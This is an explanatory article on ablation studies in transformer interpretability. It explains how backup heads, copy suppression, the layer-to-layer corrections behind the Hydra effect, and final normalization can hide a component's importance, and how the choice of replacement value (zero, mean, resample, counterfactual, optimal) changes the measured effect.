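# Backup pathways and redundancy as confounds in ablation studies of neural networks

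## What an ablation study measures

In an ablation study, researchers remove part of a trained neural network, run the network again, and treat the drop in performance as a measure of how much that part mattered. Neuroscientists similarly study what a brain can no longer do after damage to one region. Machine learning researchers use ablation mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The networks they study are usually transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models.

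### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then carries a running sum, called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, MLP layers compute on one position at a time, and both add their results to the stream. Analysing transformers in terms of the residual stream goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because heads and MLP layers only add to the stream, a head in layer 2 can influence a head in layer 9 without passing through the layers in between. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about the architecture in general.

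After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the stream, and a readout matrix turns it into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out constant terms, the computation at the last position is:

r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

score(w) = W[w] · r / S

Here e is the token's starting vector, the c's are the components' outputs, W[w] is the readout matrix's row for token w, and S is the normalization's scale, which grows with the size of the stream. Within one run S is a single number, so the score is a sum with one term per component, and it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed.

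In an ablation study, a component is any part of the network whose output an experimenter can replace during a run: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit of a learned dictionary, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a component as a place where computation happens and a feature as a hypothesis about a variable the model uses. Researchers use features because the architecture's own units are hard to interpret. Single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

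An ablation study also needs a measure of performance. A common one is the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong answer, before conversion to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to the alternatives because components add to scores and the logit difference is nearly linear in what they add. Probabilities are not linear in this way, so a component that adds 2 to an answer's score can raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed.

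### Direct effect and total effect

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's score without passing through later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) computes it without ablation, by multiplying the component's output with the readout row for the correct token. The total effect is the change in the network's output when the experimenter ablates the component and lets later components respond.

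*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines a component's total and direct effects in terms of interventions. For both, the experimenter replaces the component's output with another value. For the direct effect, the experimenter also freezes the later components at their outputs from the intact run, so that they cannot respond to the change.

One line of arithmetic connects the two. Let d be the component's direct effect in the intact run, d′ the direct effect of whatever replaces its output, and R the sum of the changes in everything downstream. Then:

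total effect = (d′ − d) + R

A good replacement contributes nothing toward the answer, so d′ is close to zero. The total effect then equals the lost direct effect only if R is zero, meaning that nothing downstream responds or the responses cancel. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2. Since −0.2 = −0.5 + 0.3, later parts of the network must have made up 0.3. This is self-repair, a change in later parts of the network, within the same run, that offsets the loss of an ablated component. It happens without any retraining or change in weights, because the later parts receive a different input and compute a different output. The normalization also contributes, since removing a term changes S and therefore every other term.

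R can also be negative. If later components build on a head's output, ablating the head disrupts their contributions as well as removing its own. McGrath and colleagues therefore expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, but in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model they found the opposite for most prompts and layers.

Like a low total effect, a low direct effect does not prove that a component is irrelevant. A component that acts at an earlier token position can influence the final score only through a later attention head, so its direct effect on the answer is zero even if the network depends on it heavily.

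### Replacement values

Later layers need some vector as input, so nobody can simply take a component out. An ablation replaces its output with a value that lacks its information about the current input, and researchers have used several such values:

- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in the output's place.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some dataset, which removes what varies across that dataset and keeps what is constant.
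- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation also takes the output from another input, but from a matched one that differs in the property under study and in little else.
- Gaussian noise blurs a value with random numbers; some experimenters add it to the component's own output, others to the starting vectors of the input.
- A fitted constant is the fixed vector with which the ablated network performs best, and in practice experimenters start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the procedure that *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes.

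*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces the fitted constant and also groups the older choices by whether the replacement value depends on the current input. Zeros, means, randomly resampled outputs and fitted constants don't depend on the input, so they remove all the information the component carried about it. Counterfactual and noised values depend on the input and may let some of that information through.

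In exchange, the counterfactual value makes the measurement more precise. To find out how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking activations from "The Louvre is in". This changes the landmark but keeps the sentence in English and about a location. Zeroing the same component would remove all of this information at once, so the resulting drop in performance would not show which part the component had carried.

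A pair of matched inputs also allows the experiment to run in two directions. Noising means running the network on the normal input and replacing one component's output with its value from the corrupted input, to see whether this breaks the behaviour. Denoising means running the network on the corrupted input and restoring one component's output from the normal input, to see whether this brings the behaviour back. Zero and mean ablation start from the normal run, as noising does. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the usual way to measure importance and proves that the two directions estimate different quantities.

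### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about compensation comes from one task in one small model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, it favored the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

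Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven roles. Head names give the layer first, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The circuit first has to detect that "John" occurs twice. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and record its position. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. Previous-token heads have already marked the word after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads, also at the second "John", attend to that word. S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S is for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next group of heads attend less to both occurrences of "John".

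That next group is the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They attend to the remaining name, with an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct one, and copy it into the residual stream, which raises the score of "Mary". Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging reduces the risk of a large loss when the model is wrong.

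The seventh role is the backup name movers, which contribute little while the name movers work and take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the name movers. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) lists the eight backups: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. In the intact model, only four of them closely resemble name movers, and one copies the wrong name from its first occurrence.

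Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar as the IOI prompts but three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice in every prompt, which the circuit uses.

### From effect size to importance

Most ablation studies rely on the inference that a component is unimportant for a task if ablating it causes only a small drop in performance. McGrath and colleagues grant that a large drop seems a reasonable definition of importance, but they warn against concluding from a small drop that a component is unimportant. This inference can fail in two ways.

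Redundancy means that two or more components each suffice for a behaviour, so removing one changes little. Wang and colleagues describe a schematic case in which two identical circuits run in parallel and the network gives the right answer if either of them does. If a right answer scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the network still scores 1 when either circuit is removed, but scores 0 when both are. The separate effects are therefore zero, while the joint effect is the whole behaviour. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which in this example equals the whole joint effect.

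A duplicate hides the loss from an ablation only where one signal is enough, either for a later component or for the metric. If two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and no later component reads either of them, ablating one lowers the logit difference by about 2. Accuracy, however, does not change as long as the model still ranks "Mary" above "John". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing metrics can make real contributors look unimportant.

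The other failure involves a component that was nearly inactive before the ablation. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The term f is zero when x equals u, and equals u otherwise. In the intact model, x supplies the entire output. Setting x to zero makes f equal u, so y doesn't change and the total effect of ablating x is zero.

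Head 10.6 in GPT-2 small behaves a little like f. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 after the name movers are removed. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

A backup component, such as 10.6, contributes little in the intact network and more once another component is removed. Backups make the components they stand in for look dispensable. A sweep that ablates one component at a time will also tend to miss the backups themselves, because removing one from the intact network has little effect. *Mechanistic Tomography* used 128 pairs of names in eight prompt formats and found that ablating the backup group did much more damage once the name movers had already been removed. Redundant components are easier to detect in principle,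 since all of them contribute in the intact run.

Ablation can also overestimate a component's importance, because the replacement value can itself cause much of a large drop in performance. Li and Janson distinguish between deleting information the network needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and inserting false information, which they call spoofing. If a name mover's output is replaced with its output on a prompt about Alice, later layers receive evidence for "Alice", which is worse than receiving no evidence. The inserted value can also conflict with the outputs of other components and produce later activations unlike any from training.

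The same objection applies to zero ablation. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, which Wang and colleagues suspected when zero ablation gave them noisy results. Setting a head's output to zero could therefore harm performance even if that output is the same on every input and so carries no information about any of them.

Li and Janson use the fitted constant to estimate how much of a measured drop comes from the replacement value itself. The fitted constant removes all information about the input, so if another input-independent replacement causes more loss, the extra loss must come from the value used. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the fitted constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation. By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the zeros.

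## How the rest of the network compensates for an ablated component

When a component's total effect is smaller than its direct effect, something later in the network has made up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda measure how much:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Both changes are the value in the ablated run minus the value in the intact run, and the logit is the score of the correct next token. The result, R in the earlier equation, is a total that doesn't separate the possible causes. A later head may have taken over the ablated head's function, a component that counteracted the ablated head may have stopped doing so, or the final normalization may have scaled up the remaining outputs. Researchers have found all three effects, sometimes in the same run.

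### Later heads take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers, since most roles in their IOI circuit had several heads. They ablated all three known name movers at once and searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output. The model still did the task, with other heads now supplying the answer. They kept the eight with the largest direct effect.

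These eight heads are also active in the intact model. Besides the four that resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the logit difference, but shifting its attention toward "Mary" is enough to make it useful. A component that was already active can therefore take over after an ablation.

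In 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the same compensation on its own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from +0.57 to +1.68. That rise of 1.11 is about four times the drop in the logit difference. The backups' contribution grew gradually as the experimenters removed more name movers, with no single threshold at which the backups became active.

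McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to study how the backups' outputs come to depend on whether the name movers are working. They multiplied the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the matrices that determine where later heads attend, and found that when a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name. The name movers therefore suppress the backups in the intact model. Once an experimenter ablates the name movers, the backups attend to "Mary" again and copy it.

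The backups must respond mostly to something in the name movers' output other than the direction that raises the score of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the change caused by the ablation, then passed the rest into the later heads' attention. Most backups responded about as strongly as they did with the direction included. McDougall and colleagues did not identify what the rest of the signal represents.

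### Suppression stops

Ablating the name movers also changes the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. McDougall and colleagues found that on ordinary text, 10.7 mostly does what they call copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

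The head's weights support this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the head's output with a version that could only perform copy suppression. On a large sample of web text, this version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

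In the IOI task the name movers copy "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and push its score down. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after this ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total recovery. Much of the apparent backup behaviour in the best-known example of self-repair is therefore weaker suppression of the right answer.

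The logit difference does not show whether a negative head is suppressing the answer less or a backup head has started to supply it. For example, it rises by 0.6 if a negative head's contribution goes from −1.0 to −0.4, and also if a backup head's contribution goes from +0.1 to +0.7.

Copy suppression can also hide the importance of the suppressing heads. Once 10.7 has lowered a token's score, the later head 11.10 suppresses that token less. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction in place, so 11.10 suppresses it more. In tasks like IOI, this compensation works against the right answer, and the self-repair measure is negative. Rushing and Nanda expect a head's self-repair to be negative if its direct effect is negative.

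McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers, too, often lower the score of the token the model is about to choose, and that they lower it less after an attention layer that was promoting the token is ablated. They call this lowering erasure, and Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance anti-erasure. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a token's score and a later component that depends on it adds −0.7x, so the pair contributes 0.3x. If zero-ablating the early component also brings the later one's contribution to zero, the score falls by only 0.3x.

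With x = 2, the early component contributes 2, the later one −1.4, and the pair 0.6. Ablating the early component changes the logit by −0.6 and that component's direct effect by −2, so self-repair is 1.4. However, no other component has replaced the missing contribution. The pair never contributed more than 0.6, so the small total effect correctly describes how much the answer depended on the early component. With the name movers, by contrast, the intact model did get its answer mainly from the heads that look dispensable after ablation. A self-repair value of 1.4 is compatible with either situation, so it does not prove that there is a hidden backup.

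The later component must also depend on the early one. If some third component drives both, ablating the early component leaves the later one's −1.4 in place, so the logit falls by the full 2 and there is no self-repair. Rushing and Nanda exclude this case from their definition of erasure.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads and measured each neuron in the final MLP layer to see which neurons compensated. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11 and examined the tokens where the final MLP layer compensated most. The neuron with the largest compensating change usually contributed negatively before the ablation and less negatively after it, although the layer as a whole almost always favoured the correct token.

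A few neurons often account for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, a 2023 model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons help on different prompts. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most helpful neurons for each token in the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. So an experimenter can't find the responsible neurons once and disable them in every later test.

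Sparse anti-erasure is only part of what happens in the layer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel out. In Llama-7B, typically only the most helpful neuron was an erasure neuron in the intact run, so the others must have compensated in some other way.

### Normalization enlarges what remains

Even a head with no attention or MLP layer after it can show self-repair, because its output still passes through the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where attention and MLP in the same layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output.

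With r and S as before, and W short for the correct token's readout row, the intact logit is W · r / S. The ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the scale to S′. The new logit is:

W · (r + Δh) / S′ = (S/S′) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The change in direct effect here is W · Δh / S, calculated with the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

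Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The remaining 11.5 is scaled up to 1.02 × 11.5 = 11.73, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the loss. At a ratio of 1.05, the same ablation would raise the logit by 0.075, to 1.05 × 11.5 = 12.075.

The ratio is usually above 1 because removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, and S is proportional to the stream's length. If h is the head's output and r is the full stream including h, then the squared length after removing h is |r|² − 2(r · h) + |h|². This is smaller than |r|² whenever r · h is greater than half of |h|². A head that strongly supports the correct token is likely to meet this condition easily, since other components often write in the same direction. A replacement output from an unrelated text is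 unlikely to point that way, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M. They applied resample ablation and selected the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect had been largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens. This share varies with the value used to replace the head's output.

Rescaling enlarges every logit in proportion, including those of wrong answers, so it recovers none of the information that the head supplied. It increases the logit difference between two answers by (S/S′ − 1) times the existing difference, so a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a difference of 10 but only about 0.05 to the difference of 2.57 in the IOI experiment above. This suggests that normalization did not produce most of the backup name movers' response. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this directly by keeping the normalization scales at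 their intact-run values, and the backups still retained about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects.

### How much of the loss the network restores

The IOI experiments cover one kind of sentence in one small model from 2019. McGrath and colleagues studied compensation during factual recall in their 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball".

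For each prompt, the researchers measured how much each attention and MLP layer directly contributed to the score of the model's preferred token. They then replaced one whole layer's output at the last token with its output on a different prompt and measured the contributions again, averaging over 15 such replacement prompts to reduce noise. The difference between the two measurements shows which later layers responded and by how much.

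In the examples McGrath and colleagues present, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. For example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLP layers also changed, and many of them lowered the token's score less than before.

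Across all prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where they were strongest. A layer that directly contributed 2 would therefore appear to contribute about 0.6 if measured by its total effect. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th. The comparison is not informative for the earliest layers, because they have almost no direct effect to restore and instead influence the answer through later layers.

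The balance between the two responses changes with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, most of the compensation came from attention layers. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit between lost direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers erasing less, rather than from other layers contributing more, as the name "Hydra effect" suggests.

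These experiments treat each attention layer as a whole, so they do not show which of its heads took over. McGrath and colleagues also could not tell whether the responding layer replaced only the lost score or also the information that other layers would have taken from the ablated layer.

Rushing and Nanda addressed the first limitation by ablating heads one at a time. They also used general text instead of a chosen task. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. They applied resample ablation to each head and calculated the resulting self-repair. Since most heads matter on only a small share of tokens, their main comparison covers the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

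Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair. The repair was imperfect on average, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's score, but by less than the lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, because researchers looking for a circuit mostly need to separate the important components from the rest, and the differences are usually large enough to do this even when self-repair considerably reduces the measured effects. Components of borderline importance can still be misclassified.

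Self-repair varies widely around its average. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another, in which case the model did better without the head. Some heads, including head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, which had substantial direct effects, showed no clear relation between direct effect and the change in logit. Ablating single heads also gave noisy results, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that McGrath and colleagues' results were noisy because ablating a whole layer is such a drastic change. No fixed correction, such as dividing every late head's total effect by 0.3, would recover the direct effects.

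Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into contributions from later heads, later MLP layers and the final normalization. Normalization restored about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. They treat this figure as a rough indication. Dividing by the direct effect gives enormous percentages when it is close to zero, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Their discussion describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair restores 60% of the direct effect and normalization restores 30%, normalization accounts for half of the self-repair.

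The measure compares the change in the output with the loss of a direct effect, so it is of little use for studying heads that work by supplying information to other heads. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation. It matters for previous-token heads and S-inhibition heads, whose contribution to IOI is almost entirely indirect.

### Why networks compensate

People do not remove attention heads when they use a language model, so it is not obvious why training would produce a network that tolerates their removal. McGrath and colleagues remark that this ability looks like a waste of parameters.

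Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Training with dropout therefore exposes a network to something like ablation. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or random skipping of layers, which counts against this explanation. They conclude that they have disproved the hypothesis, but their result shows only that compensation can arise without dropout. Dropout could still have made it stronger in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But those models also use separate matrices for reading tokens in and scoring them at the end, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

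McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, giving an advantage to networks that can tolerate the fault until the component recovers. They call this natural dropout and present no direct evidence for it. Tolerance may also arise without any special training pressure. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences and found that the models could still give the right continuation when part of the input was corrupted. But Garg and Beck regard damaged inputs and damaged components as separate problems, so their result is at most an analogy.

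Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation of self-repair. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Many heads in different layers could then do the same job. An early component writes a signal that some task is needed, such as copying a name. The first head able to do the task does it and writes a signal that it is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the second signal is missing, so a later head does the task. Self-repair would then be a side effect of how the layers share work, and the network would not need a separate mechanism for handling damage.

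Several observations fit this account. On text outside the IOI task, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model, so their role is not limited to compensating for ablation. Rushing and Nanda also gave the backups the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. In another test, they added a head's own output back into its input. Some heads then contributed less, and the more output they added, the less head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed. Such a head behaves as if its output signals that the task is already done. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two responses, so this signal is not a general feature of attention heads.

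The backups attend less to names that the name movers have copied, which also fits the idea that they respond to a signal. However, McDougall and colleagues did not find the trigger in the answer's own direction, so the content of the supposed signal remains an open question. That direction would be the obvious place for it if later heads were simply correcting a draft prediction.

There is evidence against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that later components do not seem to compensate for previous-token heads and induction heads. They suggest that the model may have dedicated heads for this work because it is so basic and is done on every prompt. Circuits with several dependent steps are another difficulty, because a later layer can't easily repeat the whole sequence. For example, the name movers need the S-inhibition heads' output, which depends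 on information from earlier heads.

The observation about induction heads now looks less secure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested compensation after removing name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. For every remaining head, it compared how much the head's own ablation effect grew after the removal with how much of the repair the head carried in a separate freezing test. The two were positively related in 11 of 12 tests on new prompts, and on average for all four groups of heads. This suggests some compensation for induction heads too. However, the average rank correlation was only about 0.12, and it concerns which heads carry more of the repair, not how complete the repair is, so induction heads could still receive much less compensation than name movers.

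The main rival explanation is that self-repair is a by-product of ablation, which can push later components into states unlike any from training. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, and became more doubtful when they found that normalization contributes to it. This contribution comes from dividing by the smaller norm of the residual stream after ablation, and would appear even if it served no function in the model. They think many other instances of self-repair may have similarly uninteresting causes. Their results don't show that all self-repair does, since normalization makes up for only part of the lost direct effect.

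If compensation is an artefact of abnormal activations, it should appear only under ablation, whereas if it comes from the way layers share work, later components should also respond when an earlier component contributes little on a natural input. The backup name movers are also active on other text, which favours the second explanation, at least for those heads.

Copy suppression also happens in ordinary runs and does not require iterative inference. Head 10.7 lowers the model's loss on normal text by suppressing words that earlier components wrongly predict will recur. Removing its direct effect makes GPT-2 small underconfident where it had been slightly overconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. They consider whether the heads limit overconfidence or correct a crude early tendency to copy. Under either explanation, suppression responds to a prediction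 and weakens whenever that prediction does, including after an ablation.

Self-repair probably has no single cause. The normalization effect is a by-product, and copy suppression is an ordinary function that also affects ablation results. The backup name movers are the best evidence for layers that share a task. Researchers who find self-repair in a new setting can't assume that any one of these explains it.

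### Corrections between neighbouring layers in newer models

In many newer models, later layers constantly correct earlier ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what different layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only built on each other's outputs, the values should be around zero or above.

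In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, however, each layer's addition pointed partly against the previous layer's, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Across about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between adjacent layers' additions averaged around −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The OLMo 7B model learned the pattern, since it was absent after 5% of training, began to appear by 21% and then grew stronger.

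To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the earlier layer's addition before the later layer read it. When they doubled the addition, the later layer opposed it more, and when they weakened it, the opposition shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed it, which is equivalent to zero ablation of the earlier layer, the later layer's output could even point in the same direction as the missing addition. This reversal was strongest in early layers. Reduced suppression and active replacement look like separate mechanisms in the IOI circuit, but here they lie along one nearly continuous response. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the replacement may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

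They also estimated the next layer's response to small changes along different directions. The next layer cancelled changes along many of the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output almost one for one, and amplified changes along others by about half. In the cancelled directions, an ablation removes what the next layer would have removed anyway. This resembles Rushing and Nanda's example with the factor raised from 0.7 to 1. The measurements are of directions in the residual stream, not answer scores, so they do not show what share of an ablation's effect the corrections hide.

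GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this systematic correction between neighbouring layers. The backup name movers and copy suppression in GPT-2 small must therefore have some other basis, and GPT-2 small is a poor guide to how common such correction is in other models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the two exceptions may come from dropout, which GPT-2 and Phi-3 both apply after their attention and MLP layers. If so, dropout discourages this form of compensation, although Wang and colleagues had proposed that dropout is why networks compensate at all.

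## Why the measured effect depends on the replacement value

Two researchers can ablate the same component on the same input and measure different effects because they chose different replacement values. For example, a toy network outputs y = a + b, where a is the component under study and b is a backup that outputs 0.8 if a is below 0.4, and 0 otherwise. On the tested input, a is 1, so b is 0 and y is 1. For mean and resample ablation, the experimenter takes the replacement values for a from a set of reference inputs, half of which give a = 0 and half a = 1.

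Zero ablation sets a to 0, which activates the backup, so y falls from 1 to 0.8. Mean ablation sets a to 0.5, which is too high to activate the backup, so y falls to 0.5. Resample ablation sets a to 0 half of the time, which gives a y of 0.8, and to 1 the other half, which leaves y at 1, so y falls by 0.1 on average.

| Replacement | Value of a | Drop in y | Drop with b frozen at 0 | Drop if the backup's threshold is 0.6 |
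|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Resample (average) | 0 or 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Freezing b at 0, its value in the intact run, prevents it from compensating. The methods still give different results, because mean ablation keeps half of a's contribution and resampling keeps all of it half of the time. Freezing b also changes which method does the most damage, from mean ablation to zero ablation.

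If the threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the mean would activate the backup as well, and the output would rise to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The intact network outputs only 0.8 or 1 on the reference inputs. The output reaches 1.3 only because the experimenter inserted a value that a never takes, but the experimenter might conclude that a had been holding the output down.

Ablation methods therefore disagree partly because of compensation and partly because of the replacement value itself, and the total effect combines the two.

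### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson start by asking how well a model could have done a task without the component. The answer should include any harm from deletion, but not harm from spoofing, which is the insertion of false information.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson use the fitted constant, and they call this method optimal ablation. Let M(x) be the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) its output when the component's output is set to a, and L a loss that compares the two. The average loss from always inserting the same value a is:

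g(a) = average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Optimal ablation inserts a*, the value that minimizes g. The loss measures how much the model's behaviour changes, because it compares the ablated model with the intact model and not with the correct answers.

No replacement that is independent of the input x can have a lower expected loss than a*, the constant that minimizes the expected loss g(a). If an experimenter draws the replacement at random, without regard to x, the expected loss is an average of g(a) over the values that might be drawn, and that average can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which the experimenter always draws the same value. The proof fails for replacements that depend on the input, since such a replacement could be the component's original output, which would add no loss.

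Optimal ablation may still involve some spoofing, because every available value may convey information to later components. Gradient descent also only approximates a*, so the measured loss can be somewhat higher than the true minimum.

Li and Janson compared six ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence containing different random names. Counterfactual mean ablation uses the average output over many such sentences.

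| Method | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson estimate that even for mean ablation, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the median component's measured loss. If a method inflated every component's loss by the same factor, the ranking of components would not change. The rank correlation of 0.590 suggests that zero ablation also changes which components look most important.

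This comparison treats counterfactual ablation as the standard. Li and Janson justify this by arguing that a counterfactual sentence shares most of its words with the original, so the inserted value conflicts little with the rest of the network. But counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth, because it may let some information about the input through. It also requires suitable sentence pairs for every new task, and designing them may be impossible for general behaviours.

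Resampling does more damage than substituting the mean because a resampled value, though a real output, is specific evidence for the wrong input, while the mean is a compromise between inputs. In the toy network, suppose the experimenter freezes b at its intact value on each reference input and measures squared error. The mean is then always wrong by 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. A resampled value is right half of the time and wrong by 1 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.5.

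Optimal ablation corrects for spoofing but not for compensation. The toy network's intact outputs on the reference inputs are 0.8 and 1, so the best constant output is 0.9. When b can respond, setting a to 0.9 gives this output with the backup inactive, and setting a to 0.1 gives it with the backup active. The loss is 0.01 either way, compared with 0.25 for the best constant value of a when b is frozen. Li and Janson's method lets the rest of the network compensate as well as it can, so a component with a good backup will look unimportant under optimal ablation too.

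### Different values trigger different amounts of compensation

Trained models also compensate more for some replacement values than for others. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 in Pythia-160M and found that normalization scaled up the remaining outputs on 90.66% of the head's high-effect tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation.

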